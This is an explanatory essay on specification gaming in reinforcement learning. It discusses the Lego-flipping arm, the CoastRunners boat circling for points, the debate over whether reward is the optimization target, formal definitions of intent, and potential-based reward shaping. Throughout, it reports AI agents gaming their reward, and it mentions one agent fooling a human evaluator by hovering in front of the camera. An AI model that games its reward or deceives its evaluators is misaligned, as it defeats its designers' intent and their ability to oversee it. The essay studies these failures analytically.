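# Classic specification gaming in reinforcement learning: means, side effects or neither when the agent represents no goal

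## What specification gaming is, and what could have the goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a designer's objective as written without achieving the outcome the designer intended. It occurs often in reinforcement learning, which trains software by scoring what it does, and in artificial evolution, which breeds programs by copying the ones that score best. A high score alone doesn't show whether an agent that exploits a loophole is using it to achieve something, because that depends on what goes on inside the agent. People usually describe such cases as if it were, saying that the agent cheats to get points or fools its evaluator to win approval.

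The definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by DeepMind researchers who had gathered around 60 examples. Their first example is a robot arm with two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down, which is easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one. This left the bottom face high off the floor and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

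Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They use "specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment and any intermediate rewards as well as the main reward. The flipped block is even good news for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve a stated objective. They also concede that there is no objective way to distinguish gaming from welcome surprises such as move 37, which startled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. The flipped block counts as gaming because the designers did not want it. The definition compares the objective people specified with what they intended, and leaves open what goal the arm had, or whether it had one at all.

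### Reward, policy and training process

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into actions. In most of the cases below it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A reward is a number that code assigns to what happened, and the training process is the algorithm that changes the policy according to the rewards. In reinforcement learning, this algorithm usually follows a gradient. It calculates which small change to each weight would make high-scoring actions more probable, then makes that change. An evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate as a whole a fitness score, copies the high scorers with random alterations and discards the rest.

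A toy version of the Lego arm shows how little the policy itself has to do with the reward. Suppose the policy has a single weight, *w*, and only two options: flip the red block or try to stack it. It flips with probability

P(flip) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)).

After each trial, the training process applies the simplest gradient rule, with a step size of 1. If the arm flipped, the rule adds *r* × (1 − P(flip)) to *w*, where *r* is the reward. If the arm tried to stack, the rule subtracts *r* × P(flip) from *w*. In this example, a flip earns 1, and the early attempts at stacking all fail and earn 0.

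At the start *w* is 0, so the arm flips half the time. On the first trial it happens to flip, *w* rises to 0.5, and the probability of flipping rises to 0.62. On the second trial it chooses the stacking action, which fails, so the reward is 0 and *w* stays at 0.5. On the third it flips again, *w* rises to about 0.88, and the probability rises to 0.71. After a few hundred more trials, the probability is above 0.99.

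The reward appears only in the update rule. When the policy acts, it uses just one number and a random draw. If an engineer deleted the scoring code after the third trial, the arm would keep flipping 71 per cent of the time, because the score was never one of its inputs. The post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point by comparing gradient training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. The breeder ends up with a dog that sits on command without ever having rewarded a dog for sitting. People tend to picture training instead as giving a dog a biscuit whenever it sits, so that it sits in order to get biscuits.

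The comparison fits the simplest algorithms best. Many systems also train a value function, a network that predicts future reward, and some choose the action with the highest prediction. Others plan using a learned model of their environment, which can also predict reward. If a policy takes a video game's screen as input, that input may include the score. So a policy can earn reward without having information about it, but particular agents may have some, and checking requires looking at how each was built.

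### Three places to look for an end

An end is an outcome that someone or something acts to bring about. In specification gaming, an end could belong to the designer, the training process or the policy, and much of the confusion about these cases comes from switching between the three without saying so.

The designer plainly has one. The people who built the Lego task wanted a stack.

The training process has an objective in a thinner sense: a formula that its updates tend to push upwards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set this formula, which they call the proxy reward, against the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about. Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy pays only for the attic, [1,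 0, 0], then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner would value them at 1 and 2. The proxy prefers the worse policy, and they call such a pair of reward functions hackable. In general, two reward functions J₁ and J₂ are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], passes the test because it never ranks one set of rooms above another when the owner ranks them the other way round. Such proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when one of them is constant.

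Their account never mentions a policy having a goal. They use "optimising" to mean running a search that produces one candidate policy after another and tends towards those with higher proxy reward. The mathematics of gaming needs a designer's preferences and a search, but a policy can be as simple as a list of rooms to clean.

The remaining candidate is the policy, which would have a goal of its own if it contained a state that represents some outcome and steers action towards it, so that changing the state would redirect the behaviour. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "goal": a success metric, by which feedback shapes an agent in training, and a target state, which the agent's policy selects actions to bring about. After training stops, the agent still selects actions, but the success metric no longer shapes it. People and other creatures that learn throughout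 their lives are shaped by feedback while they select actions, which may be why the two notions are so easy to confuse.

The sentence "the agent wanted points" confuses the success metric with the agent's goal. Points were the success metric, and training made actions that earned points more frequent. Saying that the policy wanted points also implies a target state inside the network, which the score does not establish. Careful writers use this kind of language too. Krakovna and colleagues write that the arm flipped the block "to collect the reward", and that another agent, trained on human judgements of its grasping, learned "to fool" the evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object. Taken literally, both phrases attribute a purpose to the policy, but as shorthand they do no harm to the paper's argument, which is about what designers get wrong.

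Even the word "agent" suggests a goal, since in ordinary English an agent acts for reasons. A participant in the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers* (2023) proposed to stop using it for policy networks. According to the post itself, the researchers who design training algorithms do pursue reward, and they keep the algorithms that score well. Their choices add a layer of selection on top of training. The same participant doubted that this selection is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

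### Whether training on reward makes a policy seek reward

If training carried the objective over into the policy, "the agent wanted points" would be true. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, makes the best-known argument against assuming that this happens. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents, and he limits the claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly by gradient, without planning over a learned model.

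Turner's main reason is that the mechanism in the toy example also applies to richer networks. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are presumably about rubbish and bins. Reward can strengthen a computation about reward only if that computation was already influencing what the robot did. Turner sees no reason to expect such a computation early in training, any more than one about the colour of the walls.

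He then argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that aims at high reward. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people mostly do not aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things, because both policies earn the same rewards.

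In the discussion that followed the essay, critics argued that if a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will score at least as high as a policy of doing the task. It will score higher where the two differ, which happens constantly because real reward functions are imperfect. Gradient descent moves towards policies that score higher, so the critics expected enough training to produce policies that track reward. They also thought the comparison with people was weak, because much besides reward learning shapes a human brain and many people do want thriving grandchildren.

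This reply deserves weight here because specification gaming consists of exactly the cases where reward and task diverge. A policy that aimed to stack the blocks would have passed up the easy flip and earned the Lego reward only when it managed to stack them. But the reply does not establish that a reward-tracking policy explains the flipped block. A policy that has only a habit of turning blocks over earns the same reward, and the one-weight arm shows that training can produce such a policy.

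When several policies earn equal reward, details of training that the reward function does not fix determine which one emerges. A commenter on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* pointed out that gradient descent favours high-scoring policies whose close variants also score fairly well, so a policy that fails badly when executed slightly wrong is less likely to emerge. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the alignment research group Geodesic, adds that the strategies an agent happens to try first can determine which solution it ends up with, because training reinforces early successes.

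*Physics of RL* (2026) models when the critics would be right. It accepts that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward; in the limit, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. The model divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not, gives each kind its own level of skill, and lets training increase whichever kind scores better. In a single environment, reasoning about reward takes over if it starts with more skill and the other kind does not catch up too fast, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake. Training on more environments favours it further, provided that it helps performance on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the other kind does. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

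These results are about equations, and the post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. Still, if the model is even roughly right, the classic game-playing agents are unlikely to seek reward. Most of them were trained on one game or in one simulator, starting from random weights, with no concept of reward to build on. Language models are trained more broadly, and they have been trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this second difference, which means that reinforcement learning may strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

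A policy that did not seek reward may still have sought something else. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, for example, has goals about rubbish. The Lego arm might have represented the height of one face of the block, the block's position or no outcome at all, and the debate over reward does not settle which.

### Means, side effect or neither

Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. The student's end is a good mark, and copying is the means, because the student copies in order to get the mark. Failing to learn the material is a side effect, since it results from pursuing the mark but doesn't help the student get it. If the teacher gave everyone good marks, the student would have no reason to copy. The formal tests for telling a means from a side effect are based on this kind of counterfactual.

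The natural comparison to a student who copies homework assumes a goal, because the student wants something. Whether a trained policy has a goal still needs to be shown. When a doctor taps below the kneecap and the leg kicks, the kick is neither a means nor a side effect, because both presuppose a goal and the leg has none. An exploit by a trained policy might also be neither. Without that third category, anyone who found that an exploit was not a means would have to call it a side effect, and would then be attributing a goal to the policy without showing that it has one.

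Flipping the block could have been a means, a side effect or neither. It was a means if the network represented some outcome and flipped the block to bring it about. That outcome could be remote, such as reward, or immediate, such as the block lying upside down. The flip was a side effect if the network was steering towards something else, such as moving its gripper quickly clear of the block, and tipped the block over while doing so. It was neither if the sight of a block simply triggered joint movements that training had strengthened. Some philosophers would add that a behaviour can be for something merely because selection kept it for its effect. That sense of "for" requires no representation, and it matters most for evolved creatures.

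A commenter on *Physics of RL* describes how gaming can grow without any foresight in the policy. At first the policy games its specification occasionally, at random. The reward reinforces this behaviour, so it becomes more frequent with each round of training until the policy games reliably. The finished behaviour can look like a scheme, although the policy never compared the loophole with an alternative or predicted its results.

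The answer matters in practice once someone closes the loophole. Suppose engineers weight the red block so that it cannot be turned over, without retraining the policy. If flipping was a means of getting the bottom face into the air, and the policy can find other means, the arm will probably try another, perhaps propping the block against its neighbour. The engineers then have to address the goal itself or block every way of reaching it. If flipping was a fixed habit, the arm will repeat the old motions and fail, so closing the one loophole is enough. If the engineers resume training, however, the training process may strengthen a new exploit even in a policy that represents no outcome. A series of new exploits, each appearing after the last was patched and the agent retrained, is therefore weak evidence that the policy had been looking for them.

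## How to tell a means from a side effect

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish means from side effects because people often judge a harm more severely when someone caused it on purpose than when they only foresaw it. Computer scientists have since turned the distinction into a test for machines. The test gives clear answers about an agent that always picks the best available option, but agents trained to play games may fall well short of that.

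### Double effect and oblique intent

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual illustration, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant called "loop", the side track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five, so they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) report in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that most people find it reasonable to pull the lever in the original case, but that people typically judge it less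 permissible in loop.

The same number of people die in both cases, but the man's death relates differently to the rescue. If the side track were empty, the bystander in the original case would be relieved and would still pull the lever. In the loop case he would have no reason to pull it, because the trolley would come round and hit the five. Hitting the man is therefore a means of saving the five in the loop case and a side effect of saving them in the original.

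Criminal law similarly distinguishes direct intent, which covers what a person acts in order to bring about, from oblique intent, which covers side effects he knew were virtually certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, takes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. He directly intends the payout and obliquely intends the deaths, and in England oblique intent can be enough for murder. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, has a comparable category for people who act "knowingly".

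Ashton defines this formally. Someone who intends one outcome also obliquely intends another if the probability of the other exceeds a threshold, given either the action or the intended outcome. The condition on the intended outcome covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, but they die in every case in which the owner gets his money, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

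This definition doesn't depend on how much the agent values the side effect, but it applies only to someone who already intends something else. The Law Commission's draft wording has the same structure, since it concerns results that would follow if the person succeeded in his purpose of causing some other result. Without that purpose, there is nothing for the deaths to be a side effect of, so in the strict sense an agent without an end has neither means nor side effects.

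People also use "side effect" more loosely. A car engine has no goal, but its heat is a side effect relative to what the driver wants. In this sense, a robot arm's exploit could be a side effect of the designers' attempt to teach it something, but that label depends on the designers' goal and leaves open whether the policy had one of its own.

### How finely to tell outcomes apart

The doctrine of double effect has a well-known weakness called the closeness problem. In Philippa Foot's 1967 example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. If they blow him up, they might claim that they intended only to break him into pieces and clear the opening, and merely foresaw that he would die. Hardly anyone accepts this excuse, because being blown to pieces is too close to being dead. But philosophers don't agree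 on how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

Ashton has the same difficulty with the bomber, who would presumably have preferred to get the money without destroying the plane. Whether he intended the explosion depends on how we write down his preferences, specifically on the value we give to a payout without an explosion, an outcome that could never happen.

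With machines, experiments can partly settle questions of closeness. Take the arm that earned its reward by turning a Lego block upside down. As long as it only flips the block in the ordinary way, turning it upside down also raises its bottom face, so the arm's behaviour can't show which of the two it was after, if either. An engineer can separate them by standing one block upright on a pedestal, so that its bottom face is high, and sinking an upturned block into a recess in the table, so that its bottom face is low. If the arm leaves the raised block alone but keeps working on the sunken one, the height of the face is the better candidate for what it was after.

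Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build this into their advice on modelling. Each variable should be something that an experimenter knows how to measure and set, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. They also admit that the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If a model omits the agent's actual goal but includes its immediate causes, their procedure labels those causes as the agent's goals. For example, if a model of the bomber's case left out the insurance, the explosion would be labelled as his goal.

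### A definition based on guaranteed outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the rough idea that a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. They show that this idea fails when someone has several reasons to act. Louis wants his cousin Rufus and a woman called Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where the two are going to have lunch. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were about to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The rough idea therefore implies that he intended neither death.

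Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Informally, they say an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that it too were guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

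At the centre of the formal version is an inequality:

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y fixed as under π].

Here π is the policy the agent follows, which for Bob is to light the fire, and π̂ (read "pi-hat") is some alternative, such as leaving the garage alone. U is utility, a number for how much the agent values something, and Σ adds up everything the agent values. E is the expected value, the average over the possibilities the agent is unsure about, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. Its subscript shows which policy the agent is following. Y is a set of outcomes. Fixing Y "as under π" means giving those outcomes the values they would have had under π, although the agent is now following π̂, and leaving everything else free to change.

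The left-hand side is what the agent expects from acting as it does, and the right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. When the right-hand side is at least as large, the agent doesn't need π if it already has those outcomes.

Suppose that the insurance pays Bob 10, lighting the fire costs him 1 in trouble and risk, and Alice's car is worth 0 to him. Lighting the fire is worth 10 − 1 + 0 = 9. Leaving the garage alone is worth the following amounts, depending on which outcomes come free:

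| Outcomes in Y | Value of leaving the garage alone | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Car destroyed | 0 | No |
| Insurance paid | 10 | Yes |
| Insurance paid and car destroyed | 10 | Yes |

The bottom row shows why the definition needs a further condition. The payout and the car together satisfy the inequality, but only because of the payout. Ward and colleagues therefore require Y to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set contained in it also satisfies the inequality. The payout alone meets this condition but the pair does not, so the car is excluded from Y and its destruction remains a side effect.

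Louis's case shows why Y has to be a set. Each death is worth 50 to him, so if planting the bomb subtracts 1, the plan is worth 99. Doing nothing is worth 50 if only Rufus's or only Sibella's death is guaranteed, and 100 if both are. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality contains both deaths, so he intended both.

A final refinement deals with luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders in by chance. The spy wanted that outcome, but he did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did. Ward and colleagues handle such cases by fixing each outcome only in particular circumstances, and they require the set of circumstances to be minimal as well. This corrects a fault they found in the earlier definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a result only if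 it is the best one its action could lead to. Suppose a system recommending videos earns most when users fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the earlier definition, the system intends people to watch when they are asleep, but not when its recommendations keep them watching.

### What the inequality leaves open

The verdict can depend on which alternative is chosen as π̂. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000, worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, worth 3. Working any job subtracts 1, so this one is worth 7 overall. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents, worth 2. If the alternative is no job, he intended both to get the money and to impress his girlfriend, because neither alone is worth 7 but together they are worth 8. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress his girlfriend,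 since he would have had the money anyway. For a game player, the alternative might be standing still, pressing buttons at random or playing as the designers hoped, and the definition does not specify which is right.

The inequality doesn't separate means from ends either. If lightning were going to burn down Bob's garage, the insurer would pay and Bob wouldn't need to set the fire, so by the inequality he also intended the garage to burn. That is correct, because the burning was his means of getting the payout, but the inequality gives the same result for the payout, which was his end.

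Kenton and colleagues tell them apart by cutting an outcome off from its consequences and checking whether the agent still responds to changes in it. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. By heading right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

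If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, heading right succeeds with probability 0.30 and the mouse does better to head left. So its choice depends on how its steps determine its position. If its chance of getting the cheese no longer depended on where it ended up, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. The cheese is the end, because the mouse adjusts when the cheese's usual place changes and the cheese has no further consequences to disconnect. The same check shows that the fire is a means for Bob, since he would stop caring whether the garage burned if the insurer's decision no longer depended on it.

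### Reading intentions from behaviour

The example gives Bob's beliefs and utilities, but engineers aren't given those of a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their definition that uses only behaviour. It describes the agent as a function, Γ, that takes a version of the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow there. An experimenter observes the policy in the ordinary environment, fixes some set of outcomes at the values they would have had under that policy, and observes the agent's policy again. If the policy changes, and fixing any smaller set would not have changed it, the agent intended those outcomes in the behavioural sense. In Bob's case, the experimenter would tell him that the money has already arrived and see whether he puts away the matches.

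The two versions provably agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention on its environment. It must also break ties in favor of π̂, choosing π only when π is strictly better.

Bob's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Suppose that Alice's car is certain to be destroyed and that Bob responds by leaving his garage alone. Lighting the fire is still worth 9 to him, because fixing an outcome at the value it would have had anyway doesn't change what he gains from the fire. Leaving the garage alone is worth 0, so he gives up 9, which a robustly optimal agent never does. So if such an agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed, the inequality must hold for that outcome. Conversely, if the payout is certain, leaving the garage alone is worth 10 and lighting the fire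 9, so a robustly optimal Bob has to stop. If lighting the fire costs nothing, both options are worth 10, and without the rule about ties he might burn the garage anyway.

Trained game players are unlikely to be robustly optimal, because the condition covers every intervention, including those that never come up in training. An arm that has always started with a block on a table has never gained or lost reward with a block already on a pedestal, so what it does there depends on how its network happens to generalise. Ward and colleagues concede that real systems may not fit their description of an agent precisely, but they think the behavioural test is still informative and apply it to agents that play the video game CoinRun.

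An agent's trouble with unfamiliar scenes can make this test misleading in both directions. If the arm keeps flipping a block whose bottom face is already high, it may have only a habit, or it may represent the height of the face but fail to recognise the new arrangement. If it stops flipping, the height of the face may have been its end, or the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted it. A control helps separate the last two explanations. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying to elicit the word when the user mentioned bananas, but not when the user mentioned apples. For the arm, a suitable control would be an equally odd-looking change to the scene that leaves the block's bottom face at its original height.

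A controlled test can mislead if the intervention changes something besides the outcome. When a user gave GPT-4 French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it translated them. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about. They also consider the possibility that GPT-4 already understood the text, and that naming the explosive shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

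### A frozen policy and a retrained one

For a learning system, "the policy changes" is ambiguous. It could mean that the trained network, with its weights frozen, behaves differently when the outcome happens without the agent having to bring it about, or that training again in this altered environment would produce a different network.

Kenton and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if it happens before the agent settles on a policy, so that the agent can take it into account, and post-policy if it comes too late for that. They take the distinction from Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), whose *Reasoning about Causality in Games* extends causal models to situations with several decision-makers. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, if someone rewires a heater so that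 it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but in general not the frozen policy.

A single exploit can therefore pass the test on one reading and fail it on the other. One example is the one-weight arm from the previous section, which flips the block with probability P and otherwise tries to stack it. Suppose that engineers now give the trained arm a reward of 1 on every trial, whatever it does, and subtract 0.1 for the wear that a flip causes. The arm's weight is frozen and the reward was never one of its inputs, so it still flips the block more than 99 times in 100.

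Retraining gives a different result. Start again from a weight of 0, with flips now earning 0.9 and attempts to stack earning 1. A flip happens with probability P and adds 0.9 × (1 − P) to the weight. An attempt to stack happens with probability 1 − P and subtracts P. The average change per trial is

0.9 × P × (1 − P) − P × (1 − P) = −0.1 × P × (1 − P),

which is always negative. Training now pushes against flipping on average, although a single run may still drift towards it by luck. So on the retrained reading the flip was for the reward, because the push towards it disappears once the reward comes free. On the frozen reading it was not.

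Kenton and colleagues regard this as a merit of their approach, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is a fair account of where goal-directed behaviour comes from. But if we use the retrained reading to decide whether the policy used the exploit as a means, we attribute to the policy something that belongs to the training process. The retrained reading is close to the idea of a selected function, the effect for which training kept a behaviour.

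The frozen reading is stricter, but a frozen policy can pass it. A policy with fixed weights can still respond to new inputs, just as a chess program whose code never changes can play a new move in a new position. To pass, the policy must receive inputs that reflect the altered circumstances and respond to them sensibly. The test is therefore useful only for outcomes the policy could detect, such as the position of a block or a number on the screen. If a network has no direct or indirect information about its reward, guaranteeing the reward gives it nothing to respond to, so the test on the frozen network will always come out negative for reward.

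Many game-playing systems consist of two networks that train together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find that the critic adapts to how actions change the world, while the actor adapts only to the critic's predictions. Neither network on its own matches the intuitive description of a player that changes the game in order to earn reward, but the two analysed as a single agent do. Both analyses are accurate, so even during training, whether changing the game counts as a means to reward depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

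### Whether an end has to be represented

The two readings reflect an older disagreement about what it means to have an end. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske argued that a system acts for a reason only if something inside it represents a state of affairs, and what it represents helps explain why it controls the system's movements. When a rat learns to press a lever in response to a light, for example, an internal state that registers the light comes to cause pressing because it registers the light. Applied to ends, this standard requires an internal state that represents an outcome and drives action because of what it represents. The one-weight arm doesn't meet the standard, since its single weight makes a flip more or less likely but doesn't represent any outcome.

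Daniel Dennett's standard in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is instead predictive success. An observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If the predictions succeed reliably across a wide range of situations, then for Dennett the system really does have those beliefs and wants, and no further fact about its insides could show otherwise.

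Dennett also raised the best objection to requiring representation. He recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and helped people play against the program, but nothing in the code corresponded to that thought. The tendency emerged from many lower-level rules. Similarly, a neural network's pursuit of some outcome might be spread over thousands of weights, with no separate state for an investigator to find. A defender of Dretske can reply that getting the queen out early was only a pattern in the program's moves, whereas the program did compare positions by how good they were for winning. This reply is plausible for chess programs because people wrote the part that makes the comparison. In a trained network, an investigator has to find such a part before anyone can use it as evidence.

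The predictive standard looks too broad. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so behaves optimally for something that wants to reduce the flow of water. They use the example against a formal relative of Dennett's view, on which a system is an agent if assuming it has an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Dennett can answer that physics predicts the rock's behaviour perfectly well and that attributing wishes to it adds nothing.

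A harder case involves two systems that behave identically in every situation anyone has observed. One looks up each move in an enormous table, and the other predicts the results of its possible moves and picks the one that leads to a high score. An observer who assumes that both systems want points will predict both equally well. But calling an exploit a means claims that the system made its moves because of their results, which is true only of the second system. Dennett's defenders can respond by requiring the predictions to succeed in a wider range of situations, since a table has no useful entries for situations its maker did not anticipate. That response works only if someone has observed the system in those situations. For many of the classic exploits, the surviving evidence is a recording of the agent in the one game or simulator where it trained, and a table and a planner can look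 the same there.

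## The racing boat that circled for points

One of the best-known recordings of specification gaming shows a boat going round in circles and repeatedly catching fire. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post about the video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course.

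OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

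The agent played on a software platform that OpenAI had introduced about two weeks earlier in *Universe* (2016). An agent on this platform receives the pixels on the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. For browser games that display a score, a separate neural network reads the number off the screen, and the platform passes it on as the reward. If OpenAI connected CoastRunners this way, the training process received the score as reward, and the policy also received it as digits in the image. The boat's policy may therefore have had some information about its reward, unlike the one-weight Lego arm, which had none.

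Clark and Amodei left out much of the information needed to explain the behaviour. They don't name the learning algorithm or say how many agents they trained and how many of those settled in the lagoon. They also don't report any tests with the targets moved or the game changed in another way. OpenAI released a starter agent for Universe that used the A3C algorithm, but no evidence shows that the boat's agent did. The company has since deprecated Universe in favour of another library, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rely on old software.

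### Why circling pays better than racing

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to rewards that come later. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a point earned ten steps from now counts as 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904 of a point. OpenAI published neither the discount nor the number of points per target, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that circling earns 3 points every 10 steps for ever, while racing earns 1 point every 10 steps for 200 steps, after which the race is over. Writing q for 0.99¹⁰, the two plans are worth

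loop: 3 × (q + q² + q³ + …) = 3q / (1 − q) ≈ 28.4

course: q + q² + … + q²⁰ = q(1 − q²⁰) / (1 − q) ≈ 8.2.

The designers could add a bonus for finishing, but it would arrive at step 200, where each point counts as only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. To make racing the better plan, the bonus would have to make up a difference of about 20.2. That would take more than 20.2 / 0.134, or about 151 points, while all the targets on the course together are worth only 20.

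Most of the loop's advantage comes from how close together the targets are. In the first 200 steps, circling earns about 24.6 discounted points, three times as much as following the course, so it would still earn more if the game ended there. Changing the discount doesn't make finishing the better choice either. At 0.999 per step, the finishing bonus would have to exceed about 342, because later laps count for more. At 0.9, a point at the finish is worth less than a billionth of a point now, so the bonus would have to exceed about 1.5 billion.

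The policy may never have compared the two plans. OpenAI wrote that agents in standard training twitch at random at first and learn, over tens of millions of trials, to repeat whatever happens to earn reward. A boat that drifted into the lagoon early on could have learned to circle there without ever finishing a race.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers give along the way because the final outcome alone is hard to learn from. They say this changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own score and mentions no separate reward for finishing.

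The difference matters because the theory of shaping starts from a task that already has a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what one can add to that reward without changing which policy is best. Their answer is a reward F for moving from a state s to a state s′, with the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount, and Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for coming down, so it can't gain overall by going in a cycle.

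Adding up the shaping rewards shows why the best policy stays the same. The first move earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second earns γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is discounted to γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) because it comes a step later, so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Further moves cancel in the same way, and over a long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in the same state gets this same total, so the shaping can't change how the policies rank. Ng and colleagues also prove the converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal.

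*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a bicycle on a short path to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point each time, so without discounting, a rider who repeats this for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, the round trip loses 2, as it did under the original rewards. The same problem occurred in an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

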